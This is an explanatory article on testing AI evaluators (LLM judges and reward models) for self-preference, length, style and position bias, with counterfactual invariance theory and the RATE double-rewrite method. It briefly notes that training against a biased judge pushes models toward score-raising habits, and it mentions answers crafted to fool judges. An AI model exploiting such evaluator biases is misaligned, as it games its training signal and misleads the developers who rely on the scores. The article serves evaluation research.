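# Counterfactual invariance tests for self-preference and style bias in AI evaluators

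## What is an AI evaluator, and when is its verdict biased?

An AI evaluator is a model that scores or compares answers, usually ones written by other AI models. Developers use evaluators because human ratings are slow and costly, and because much of what people ask chatbots has no answer key that a simple program could use to check the reply. An evaluator's verdict can depend on things that have no bearing on quality, such as an answer's length, its formatting or which model wrote it. To check for this dependence in a counterfactual test, the tester changes one property of an answer, keeps everything else the same as far as possible, and sees whether the verdict changes.

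### Judges and reward models

An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, prompted to score an answer or choose between two. A *reward model* reads an answer and returns a single number. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) points out that a reward model is typically also an LLM, but outputs a score instead of text.

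Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard way to train a reward model. For each prompt, people, a language model or an automatic check pick the better of two answers. The reward model then learns scores r that predict these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted chance that A wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points to 88%. The formula doesn't represent why A won. If the raters mostly picked longer answers because they were more complete, a model that rewards length may fit the data nearly as well as one that rewards completeness.

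An LLM judge can either score one response or compare two. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) writes scoring as y = LLM(I, Q, R), where I is the instruction, Q the question and R the response, and comparison as y = LLM(I, Q, R₁, R₂). Comparing every pair of models takes many judgments when there are many models to rank, since ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Comparison tends to agree better with human raters, because the judge can weigh each answer against the other. But according to the research that *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews, comparison is also more easily swayed by superficial traits such as verbosity and tone, while scoring one answer at a time is more vulnerable to answers designed to fool the judge. Reward models (*JudgeBench*, 2024) score each answer independently, so the order of two answers cannot affect their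 scores.

Evaluators' verdicts have two main uses, measurement and training. Benchmarks and public leaderboards use them to rank models. In training, Malik and colleagues list several uses of reward models, including filtering data and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model until its answers earn high scores. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate answers once a model is in use. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) notes that the pairwise verdicts of LLM judges can also serve as training feedback, and *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) proposes a single scorer for both purposes. A biased evaluator therefore misplaces models in rankings and, when used in training, makes the next model more likely to produce whatever the evaluator favours.

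Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, describes a current use of LLM judges in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In its AA-Briefcase benchmark, models work on 91 business tasks and submit files. LLM judges check each submission against pass/fail criteria and compare submissions in pairs for analytical quality and presentation. The results make up 15% of the firm's public Intelligence Index. For the comparisons, the firm draws one judge at a time from a panel of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash to reduce bias toward submissions from the same model or model family. This spreads any such bias but doesn't necessarily cancel it. If each judge did favour its own family, a new Claude model would benefit in about a third of its comparisons, while a model from a fourth developer would get no such advantage. Artificial Analysis looked for this bias on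 a separate legal benchmark with a similar panel and found little.

### The biases on the list

Much of the vocabulary comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study of LLM judges. Its main result was that, on 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where both named a winner, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. Zheng and colleagues then examined how the judges went wrong. The design of those tests is still relevant, although the models tested are long out of date.

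*Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice and showed each pair of very similar answers to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%.

*Verbosity bias* is a preference for longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing of value. In one test, GPT-4 rephrased the numbered lists in 23 answers without adding information, and each rephrased list was placed before the original, so that five items became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only two.

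Zheng and colleagues called the third bias self-enhancement. Most later work, such as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), uses the term *self-preference*, meaning that an evaluator rates its own output above an equally good output by another author. Zheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of humans. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. The researchers did not conclude that self-preference existed, because their data were limited and they did not see how to run a controlled test, which would have required rephrasing an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

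*Style bias* is a preference for formatting, tone or wording when the substance is equal. *Family bias* extends self-preference to other models from the evaluator's own developer or model line. Family bias is easy to mislabel. *Judging the Judges* (2026) first gave its judges pairs of one Gemini answer and one Claude answer. If a GPT-4o judge tends to prefer Claude on such pairs, that doesn't show whether it favours itself, because neither answer is its own.

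The list of biases has since grown. *Justice or Prejudice?* collected twelve in a benchmark called CALM and tested most of them by changing one thing in the prompt.

| Bias in CALM | What the tester changes or reveals |
|---|---|
| Position | The order of the two answers |
| Verbosity | Padding without new content |
| Compassion fade | Names of known models in place of "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" |
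| Bandwagon | A claim that most people prefer one answer |
| Distraction | An irrelevant detail about one assistant |
| Fallacy oversight | A broken step of reasoning before a correct result (here the verdict should change) |
| Authority | An invented citation |
| Sentiment | A cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone |
| Diversity | A note that gives one assistant a group identity |
| Chain of thought | Whether the judge reasons in writing before its verdict |
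| Self-enhancement | The judge's own answers among those it scores |
| Refinement awareness | The information that an answer is a revised version |

Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of these tests in October 2026, and the results had changed. They counted how many verdicts in a hundred changed, beyond those that change when the same prompt is sent twice. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 for each of five LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, two older judges. All five newer judges now penalize padding, enough to turn against the better answer when it is padded. Emotional tone still affects their verdicts. A test that pads only the worse answer, as CALM's does, would make this aversion to padding look like good judgment.

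### When a preference is a bias

Zheng and colleagues could draw a conclusion about length because both versions of an answer in their length test held the same information. They could not draw one about self-preference because the answers in that test came from different models and differed in more than authorship. A judge that prefers its own answers may simply write better ones. Agreement with human raters doesn't show that a judge is unbiased either, since verbosity and tone sway people too.

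The same problem arises with length when a tester uses unedited answers. Suppose a short answer to "Why is the sky blue?" explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. A longer answer also explains why the sky is not violet, even though air scatters violet light more strongly than blue. If a judge gives the short answer 6 points and the long one 8, the tester cannot tell from the scores alone whether the extra points are for the length or for the explanation about violet.

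More data of this sort would not help. A judge might ignore length and give every complete answer 8 points and every incomplete one 5. If 80 of 100 long answers are complete, but only 30 of 100 short ones, the long answers average 7.4 points and the short ones 5.9. The judge appears to add 1.5 points for length, and would still appear to after a million answers. Completeness is a *confounder* because it influences both the score and the attribute under test, length, since an author with more to cover writes more.

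Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, express what the tester wants in the language of causal inference. Let W be the attribute, with W = 1 for a long answer and W = 0 for a short one. Every answer then has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), the answer in its long version, and Y(0), the answer in its short version, identical in all other respects. With R for the evaluator's score and X for the prompt, the *average treatment effect* is

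ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

where E stands for the average over prompts and answers. It is the mean change in score when length changes and nothing else does. The comparison of averages from the previous paragraph estimates something else, E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0], which mixes the effect of length with that of everything that tends to accompany it. For the imaginary judge the ATE is zero.

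A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions. It has the short answer about the sky, but no longer answer with the same content. The long answer in the example cannot fill that gap because it also explains violet. Statisticians call the inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference. In medicine the problem is permanent, since a patient either takes the drug or does not. But an evaluator will score any text, so a tester who can produce the missing version can observe both outcomes. The comparison isolates the effect of length only if the new version differs in length alone.

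Because the ATE is an average, it can also be zero when padding changes every score, for example by raising half of them by a point and lowering the other half by a point. *Counterfactual invariance* is the stricter condition that no answer's score changes. Reber and colleagues also point out that the effect of adding an attribute to answers that lack it can differ from the effect of removing it from answers that have it.

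A *mediator* is something through which a cause produces its effect. If restating the short answer about the sky three times raises its score from 6 to 7, the padding may work by making the answer look thorough. That appearance of thoroughness would then be the mediator. Testers have to hold confounders constant, but holding a mediator constant would remove part of the effect they set out to measure. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) treats length as a confounder when it tests for other biases in its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, and discards pairs of answers with very unequal lengths.

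The meaning of self-preference depends on which effects of authorship on the score count as bias. A capable judge writes good answers, which earn high scores because of their quality. This effect is legitimate, and the definition of self-preference excludes it by requiring equal quality. Authorship may also affect the score through familiar wording, if a judge rates text more highly because it resembles what the judge would have written. Most testers would count that effect as bias.

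The tester has to decide which attributes should not affect a verdict. This cannot be settled statistically, because an attribute is *spurious* only relative to some standard. Artificial Analysis asks its judges which of two submissions is more professionally presented, so on that part of its benchmark they should prefer good formatting. Whether a preference for longer answers is a bias depends on what the extra text contains. In *Judging the Judges*, three of five judges favoured longer answers regardless of what the extra text contained, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised filler but still rewarded more complete answers.

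### Biases that nobody has listed

Each of these tests was built to check for a bias that somebody already suspected, such as that order or padding might matter. Artificial Analysis' *Decision Index v2.1* also includes a test of this kind, which checks whether a model's decision holds when its options change position or wording. An *unnamed bias* is one that was not on the tester's list before the test began.

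The method of Reber and colleagues does not require the tester to list the confounders in the data, which is a real advantage, but the tester must still name the attribute being tested. The name is needed to label each answer as having the attribute or not, and to instruct a language model to rewrite the answer with that attribute reversed, so that the two versions can be compared. The tester cannot try every attribute, because a text has indefinitely many. Zheng and colleagues examined three biases, and CALM has twelve. JudgeBiasBench tests for one that is not among those twelve, a preference for concrete detail such as figures and technical terms. There is no reason to think that the list is now complete.

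A tester also cannot get the missing entries from the evaluator itself. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the criteria of reward models as implicit in human choices or in the model's parameters, and those of general-purpose LLM judges as opaque. LLM judges give reasons when asked, but the reasons can mislead. In one case from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred the first of two answers as the more detailed, then reversed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Comparing verdicts with *gold labels*, which are verdicts from humans or an answer key used as the standard of quality, shows how often an evaluator errs, but not which property of the answers caused the errors.

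Unlisted influences can also distort the tests for listed ones. When Lukassen and colleagues gave judges answers rewritten in an emotional tone, some rewrites flipped almost every judge's verdict and others flipped almost none. The tone may have caused this, but an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear, and clarity was one of the qualities that separated better answers from worse ones in that test. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that only rewrites that hold clarity fixed could show how much of the effect is due to tone.

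## What does counterfactual invariance require, and can it be verified?

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) introduced the formal definition of counterfactual invariance in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They wanted to formalize a common kind of test, in which someone changes a detail of a text, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and checks whether a classifier still predicts the same sentiment.

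In their notation, X is the text that a model reads, which for an evaluator is the prompt and the answer together. Z is an attribute that should not matter, such as length, and f(X) is the model's output, here the score. X(z) stands for the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had been different. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

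apart from cases whose total probability is zero. If Z is length, the 100-word and the 500-word version of an answer must receive the same score, and the same must hold for every other answer and every other pair of lengths.

LLM judges can return different verdicts on the same prompt, which would make exact equality fail by chance. A tester can avoid this problem by defining f(X) as the average score over repeated runs on one text. Averaging over different answers instead tests only the weaker condition, that the average effect is zero. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use this weaker condition in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They call a judge unbiased if its expected score stays the same after an edit that preserves content, and they measure the change as a mean shift over hundreds of answers.

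### A zero average effect is not invariance

Suppose a judge adds one point for a bullet list in an essay and subtracts one point for a bullet list in a code answer. A tester takes 50 essays and 50 code answers and has the judge score each with and without bullets. The average effect is 0.5 × (+1) + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, yet all 100 scores change, so the judge fails invariance on every item. The average also depends on the mix of items, and would be +0.6 with 80 essays and 20 code answers.

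Statisticians have long distinguished the two conditions. *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (2014) explains that Jerzy Neyman proposed testing whether a treatment has no effect on average, while Ronald Fisher proposed testing whether it has no effect on any individual. Fisher's hypothesis implies Neyman's, but not the reverse. According to *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment* (2015), Neyman apparently saw less practical use in detecting individual effects that average out to zero. His view is reasonable when, for example, a farmer must fertilize a whole field or none of it.

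It is less reasonable for evaluators, because a model can use bullets selectively. A zero average effect means only that a model gains nothing on average by always using bullets rather than never using them. A model that uses them in essays but not in code gains half a point on the balanced set. Training a model against such a judge would push it towards that habit.

Real judges show the same pattern in milder form. Xu and colleagues inserted a plausible academic citation into answers from nine benchmarks, 500 answers from each, and had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, score them out of ten. The average shift across the nine benchmarks was only +0.02, but the citation raised scores by 0.21 on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and lowered them by 0.16 on SocialMaze, which tests social reasoning. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap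 between these two benchmarks. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) likewise reports that, for judges of code, the size and even the direction of an effect vary with the task.

*AMEL* (2026) varied the conversation before the item under judgment, rather than an attribute of the answer. The mean shift was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but the most frequent verdict changed in 15.3% of 8,387 combinations of model, item and context. Some of those changes may be due to chance.

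### What ordinary data can show

Veitch and colleagues assumed that the tester has no counterfactual pairs, only ordinary texts, each with a recorded value of Z and a label Y that the model should predict. Because invariance then concerns texts that nobody has observed, they worked out what it would imply for the observed texts.

Their first step is to divide the text by causal role. Take product reviews, where Y is the number of readers who found a review helpful and Z is the reviewer's sentiment. One part of the text does not depend on Z, such as a remark about which sizes the shop stocks. Another part does not influence Y, perhaps a few cheerful adjectives. The remaining part both depends on Z and influences Y. For instance, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, and readers may find it more helpful for that reason. An invariant predictor can use only the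 part that Z does not influence, though nobody has to locate these parts in an actual review.

The second step is to ask whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Veitch and colleagues call these the causal and anti-causal directions. Helpfulness votes fit the causal direction because readers vote after reading. A film review with a star rating fits the anti-causal direction because the reviewer's opinion of the film shapes the text. In either case, Y and Z can also be associated for reasons unrelated to the text. They may share a common cause (*confounding*), or the dataset may include only items that meet some condition related to both (*selection*).

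Their Theorem 3.2 lists what an invariant predictor must satisfy in each structure.

| Structure | Observable sign of invariance |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| The text causes the label, possibly with confounding but without selection | f(X) is independent of Z |
| The text causes the label, possibly with selection but without confounding, and the association is purely spurious | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

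Independence means that the scores have the same distribution at every value of Z. If Z is length, for example, long and short answers receive each score equally often. Independence given Y means that this holds among texts with the same label. An association is *purely spurious* if the rest of the text does not help predict the label once we know Z and the part of the text that Z does not influence.

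The two signs generally conflict. For example, suppose human raters give one point for a correct answer and another for a long answer, and correctness is unrelated to length. A judge that scores only correctness is invariant to length, and its scores are independent of length. But among answers that received exactly one point from the raters, the short ones are all correct and the long ones are all wrong, so the judge always favours the short ones. A tester who compared answers with equal human scores would wrongly conclude that the judge has a strong length bias.

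The opposite mistake is possible with film reviews. If comedies earn more stars than horror films, a good predictor of stars will score reviews of comedies higher on average, even if it ignores genre. Its scores should be unrelated to genre only among reviews with the same rating.

### Which structure fits a human verdict

A rater reads a chatbot's answer and scores it in response, so the text causes the label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, model human preferences this way, with the prompt and the answers as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the theorem to reward models that learn from such choices and arrive at the second row of the table, where the score should be independent of the spurious attribute across all answers.

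Some reference labels, however, are chosen before the text is written rather than in reaction to it. For example, a tester may ask a model to write a flawed answer and then label the result "flawed". This resembles the anti-causal case, because the label shaped the text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that the instruction that produces the flaw may also determine the answer's surface form, so that a simple rule about length can reproduce the labels. When Veitch and colleagues trained a classifier on anti-causal data to satisfy the condition from the wrong row, it became more sensitive to edits.

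Even with human reactions, the second row applies only if the data were not selected. Selection may be present if a dataset keeps only answers that raters liked, or only pairs on which they agreed. The third row then requires a purely spurious association, and that requirement fails whenever longer answers please raters because they contain more. When it fails, the theorem provides no observable sign of counterfactual invariance.

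Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that reward model scores have no common scale across prompts, because Bradley–Terry training depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model adds ten points to every answer to a how-to question, where bullet lists are common. Its preferences among answers to any one prompt stay the same, but answers with bullets now score much higher on average, so independence fails. Invariance is unaffected because X(z) and X(z′) share a prompt.

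The graphs also assume that the part of the text that Z does not influence is statistically independent of Z. The imaginary judge that scores answers only on completeness is invariant to length, but it would fail the test in the second row because it gives long answers higher scores on average. Veitch and colleagues name this assumption as their main limitation.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a more general condition that fixes the problem. An invariant evaluator's score must be independent of Z given any set of variables that removes the confounding when held fixed. Among complete answers, the imaginary judge gives the same score at every length, as the condition requires. But to use this condition, the tester must already know that completeness is a confounder and have recorded it.

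### Why passing the test does not establish invariance

Return to the judge of bullet lists and suppose that it scores essays and code answers as follows.

| | Without bullets | With bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 6 | 7 |
| Code answer | 7 | 6 |

In a dataset where the four cells are equally common, half of the answers without bullets get 6 points and half get 7, and the same is true of the answers with bullets. The scores are therefore independent of bullets, not just equal on average, so the judge passes the test in the second row. However, its score on every item still changes when bullets are added or removed. Splitting the data by task would reveal this, but a tester would only do that if they suspected that the task mattered.

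Veitch and colleagues state that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, for two reasons. Invariance requires each text's score to stay the same when Z changes, but the conditions require only independence across the whole distribution, where opposite changes can cancel. Z can also influence the score without any visible association, for instance if the data contain no texts at the values of Z where the influence appears, or if the graph omits a common cause of Z and the text.

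Fawkes and Evans asked how large the gap can be. Suppose a judge gives pass/fail verdicts and the only attribute being tested is padding. Each answer passes either way, fails either way, passes only when padded, or passes only when unpadded. A tester pads a random half of the answers, shows the judge one version of each, and finds that 50% pass in both groups. The judge could be invariant, with half of the answers passing either way and half failing either way. Padding could also change every verdict, with half of the answers passing only when padded and half only when unpadded. Any mixture of these two populations would produce the same data, so testing more answers would not distinguish between them.

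They prove that, in general, no set of independences bounds P(f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))), the share of texts on which the verdict stays the same. A lopsided pass rate can narrow the range somewhat, but the independence itself does not. If 90% of answers pass in both groups, at most 20% of the verdicts can change, because at most 10% of answers fail in each version.

They also show that, among causal models with discrete variables that satisfy the independences, the invariant ones have measure zero, which roughly means that a model drawn at random would almost never be invariant. This is less damaging than it sounds, because evaluators are not drawn at random. For example, a program that strips out all formatting before scoring an answer is invariant to formatting by construction.

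Some published tests rely on even weaker signs than independence. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) groups answers by length and compares the average reward in each group as evidence about invariance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length between two answers, and found it below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Both are useful checks for a general bias towards longer answers, but the judge of bullet lists would pass equivalent tests for bullets.

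Testers who can obtain both versions of an answer, for example by rewriting it, can test invariance directly by comparing the two scores. One pair with different scores refutes invariance, but equal scores on a sample of pairs don't prove it for every answer. If 300 randomly chosen answers all keep their scores after an edit, the tester can be 95% confident that the same kind of edit changes the scores of fewer than 1% of answers in the population sampled.

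### When invariance is the wrong demand

Invariance alone does not show that a judge is good, because a judge that gives every answer 7 points is invariant to every edit. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure how often a judge changes its verdict after an edit that should change it. Their edits altered how far a scientific claim went beyond its evidence, and human annotators decided which edits mattered. At settings where seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones.

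Invariance can also require an evaluator to ignore useful information. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor leaves out the part of the text that both depends on Z and influences the label, even where that part would improve predictions in every setting. Length, for example, can reflect how much information an answer contains. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare ordinary answers with altered ones. Detailed answers won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers less often. But answers pasted three times over usually lost to the originals, as did answers filled with unrelated material. The researchers concluded that length affected the verdicts mainly through the amount of information.

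An evaluator's score should therefore stay the same if changing the length means padding, but it need not if the change means giving the author more room. Reber and colleagues consider some ambiguity of this kind unavoidable because attributes such as helpfulness have no single agreed meaning. They recommend making the rewriting instruction as specific as possible.

Suppose Z is the model that wrote the answer, so that X(z) is the answer model z would have written to the same prompt. Almost everything in the answer depends on its author, including whether it is correct, so a judge invariant to Z would have to give the strongest and weakest models the same score. Fawkes and Evans prove a more general result for discrete variables. They show that in almost all causal models, an invariant function uses only inputs that Z does not influence, so it must be constant if Z influences every input.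 A test for self-preference therefore needs either a narrower attribute, such as the name shown above the answer, or some way to hold quality equal.

The right answer can also vary by prompt. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say that a summary should be more concise than creative writing. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant to the query. The same issue arises with the judge that favours bullets in essays and penalises them in code, since someone could defend the penalty on the ground that bullets get in the way of code. The judge fails invariance on every item under any standard, but that doesn't settle whether it is biased on every item.

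Veitch and colleagues leave that question to the analyst. Human preference data look much the same whether length misled the raters or the extra content helped them. Wang and colleagues represent rater bias with an arrow in their causal graph from the spurious attribute directly to the human label, but the arrow is an assumption. They say in a footnote that "true" causality in their method refers to what the user believes to be true.

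Demir and colleagues make this decision more explicitly. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender mentioned, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect a correct response, following a policy they developed with domain experts. For example, a patient's sex might matter in a medical question, but an applicant's sex would not matter in a request for a cover letter. These labels are still judgements that other experts might disagree with. But if testers record them before the test, they cannot reclassify an awkward result afterwards, and critics can dispute the labels separately from the measurement.

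### Why the attribute needs a name

The definition of invariance, the theorem and the tests that follow from either all depend on Z, the attributes the judge is supposed to ignore. A judge could be invariant to length and bullet lists and still add a point for confident wording. A tester can't avoid listing these attributes by demanding invariance to every attribute, because some series of edits turns any answer into any other, and a judge that ignored all edits would give every answer the same score.

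The alternative is to name the qualities that should affect the score and treat everything else as spurious. If two answers are equally correct, complete and clear, any difference between their scores is then a bias, even if nobody had thought of the attribute that caused it. But this requires a reliable way to judge whether the answers are equal in those respects, which is usually what people want an evaluator for, and a difference in scores would not identify the attribute that caused it. The list of qualities can also be incomplete. If it omitted warnings about side effects, a judge that rewarded a medical answer for including one would appear biased.

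## How can an answer be rewritten so that only one thing changes?

A program can make some edits exactly, such as swapping two answers or stripping out markup without altering a word. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, builds its counterfactual pairs from rules for each domain instead of asking a language model for open-ended rewrites. But no simple rule can make an answer longer, more cheerful or more helpful without changing anything else, so testers usually use a language model for those edits.

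Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers, with instructions such as making an answer longer but changing nothing else. Rewriting about 25,000 film reviews twice cost roughly $60. However, GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it was told to change. If the original has typos and the rewrite has none, the difference between their scores includes the effect of the typos. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) deals with this by rewriting the rewrite.

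### Three estimates of the same effect

Let w = 1 for the n₁ answers in a dataset that have the attribute and w = 0 for the n₀ answers that lack it. As before, R(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. Re(y, 1) is the language model's rewrite of y with the attribute, and Re(y, 0) is its rewrite without it.

The naive estimate uses no rewrites, only the two group means:

naive = (1/n₁) Σ R(x, y) over answers with w = 1, minus (1/n₀) Σ R(x, y) over answers with w = 0

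Each of the other two estimates is the average, across answers, of the score for the version with the attribute minus the score for the version without it.

| Estimate | If the answer has the attribute | If the answer lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) | R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y) |
| RATE | R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) | R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

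RATE never uses the score of the original, which serves only as a starting point.

To test this, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should have no effect, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. In their worked example, 30% of the words in those reviews have typos.

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE estimate |
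|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The first review opens with "It wsa great to see smoe". GPT-4o changed this to "Great to see some", and then to "It was great to see some". The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that opening with a vowel sharply lowers the reward. RATE compares the two rewrites, which are both free of typos, and gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Across both reviews, the naive estimate is −2.4, the single-rewrite estimate is −1.0 and the RATE estimate is −0.05.

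RATE can work even if the rewriter doesn't correct every typo. In another review from the experiment, GPT-4o tidied the opening sentence, which it had to rearrange anyway, and left the rest misspelled. The original scored 0.0520, the first rewrite 0.0618 and the second 0.0620, on a different scale from the reviews above. The single-rewrite estimate is −0.0098, but the RATE estimate is only 0.0002, because both rewrites contain the remaining typos.

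### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide an answer's properties into the target attribute W, properties Z that the rewriter never changes, such as topic, and properties ξ that it may change by accident, such as spelling. They then make two assumptions.

One assumption is that the accidental properties of a rewrite come from the same probability distribution whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it. Individual errors can still differ between rewrites.

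The other is that these errors have an additive effect on the score:

R = R_WZ(x, w, z) + R_ξ(x, ξ)

A typo must cost a long answer as much as a short one, for example. For an answer that has the attribute, the expected RATE difference is then

R_WZ(x, 1, z) + E[R_ξ(x, ξ″)] − R_WZ(x, 0, z) − E[R_ξ(x, ξ′)]

where ξ′ belongs to the first rewrite and ξ″ to the second. The two expectations are equal because ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution, and only the effect of W remains. Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is then unbiased for randomly sampled answers and bounded scores, with a typical error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They describe the assumptions as sufficient conditions, which serve to show that the method can work at all.

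A simple example breaks the assumption about direction. Suppose a judge gives one point per correct fact and ignores length, while the rewriter adds two correct facts whenever it lengthens an answer and drops two whenever it shortens one. A long answer with six facts scores 6, then 4 when shortened, then 6 when lengthened again. A short answer with four facts scores 4, then 6 when lengthened, then 4 when shortened again. RATE estimates a length effect of +2 in both cases, although the true effect is zero, and a larger sample would give the same result.

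The additivity assumption fails if, for example, a judge overlooks typos in short answers but takes two points off long answers that contain any. Suppose all the originals contain typos and the rewriter always corrects them. The effect of length on these originals is −2, but RATE compares a clean long version with a clean short one, so its estimate is 0. RATE has measured how the judge treats text that a language model has tidied up. That may be good enough for a judge that grades chatbots, but it would be a poor guide to how the same judge treats students' essays.

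The rewriter also has to be able to change the attribute in both directions, and sometimes it can't. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make a list of five hit songs less helpful, and it cut the answer to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When they asked it to make that sentence helpful, it added some friendly words but no songs. The original answer scored 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043 when the original is compared with the first rewrite, and 0.009 with RATE, which compares the two rewrites. The second rewrite made the estimate worse here because the first had already removed most of what made the answer helpful.

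### Results on test cases and real reward models

Reber and colleagues tested the estimators by planting misleading correlations in real datasets. As they increased the share of misspelled words in the vowel experiment, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should respond to a review's opinion, not its length. They resampled about 9,000 film reviews, raising the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100% and lowering the share of negative reviews that were long to zero. The naive estimate changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate did not change. In a third experiment, they varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in a set of chatbot answers. The naive estimate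 of the effect of helpfulness rose with the correlation, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, with RATE's changing less.

These experiments are good evidence that RATE resists correlations in the data, but weaker evidence that it measures effects accurately, because the correct value was either close to zero or unknown. They also could not have revealed the error from the rewriter that adds and drops facts, because that error would be the same at every level of correlation and the estimate would look stable.

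On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues concluded that the apparent length bias of these models may come mainly from naive measurement. In one of their samples, GPT-4o lengthened a short, sloppily typed answer about video games, and the answer's score rose from 0.117 to 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened it again, the score fell only to 0.147, so about four fifths of the gain did not come from length.

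The company NCSOFT trained a reward model to correct several suspected biases in an earlier one, FsfairX, including length bias. By RATE's estimates, the new model improved less on length than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity. A rewriter that adds facts when lengthening an answer would normally inflate the effect of length, so that error is unlikely to explain why RATE's estimates were small. But the models date from 2024, and the result does not show that evaluators in general have little length bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same double rewrite and found a 60.1% preference for the more verbose version.

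### Adding an attribute and removing it

RATE also gives separate estimates for answers that have the attribute and answers that lack it. In the language of medical trials, these are the effects on the treated and on the untreated:

ATT = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1]

ATU = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 0]

The average treatment effect is the mean of the two, weighted by the share of answers in each group.

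The ATT and ATU can have opposite signs, as they can for the imaginary judge that adds a point for bullet lists in essays and subtracts one in code answers. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers with bullets are essays, but only 20 of 100 answers without bullets are, and the rest are code. The ATT is 0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6, and the ATU is 0.2 × (+1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. Removing bullets from the answers that have them would lower scores by 0.6 on average, and so would adding bullets to the answers that lack them. The average treatment effect across all 200 answers is zero. A developer deciding whether to add bullets to plain answers needs the ATU, while someone measuring how much the existing bullets contribute to a model's score needs the ATT.

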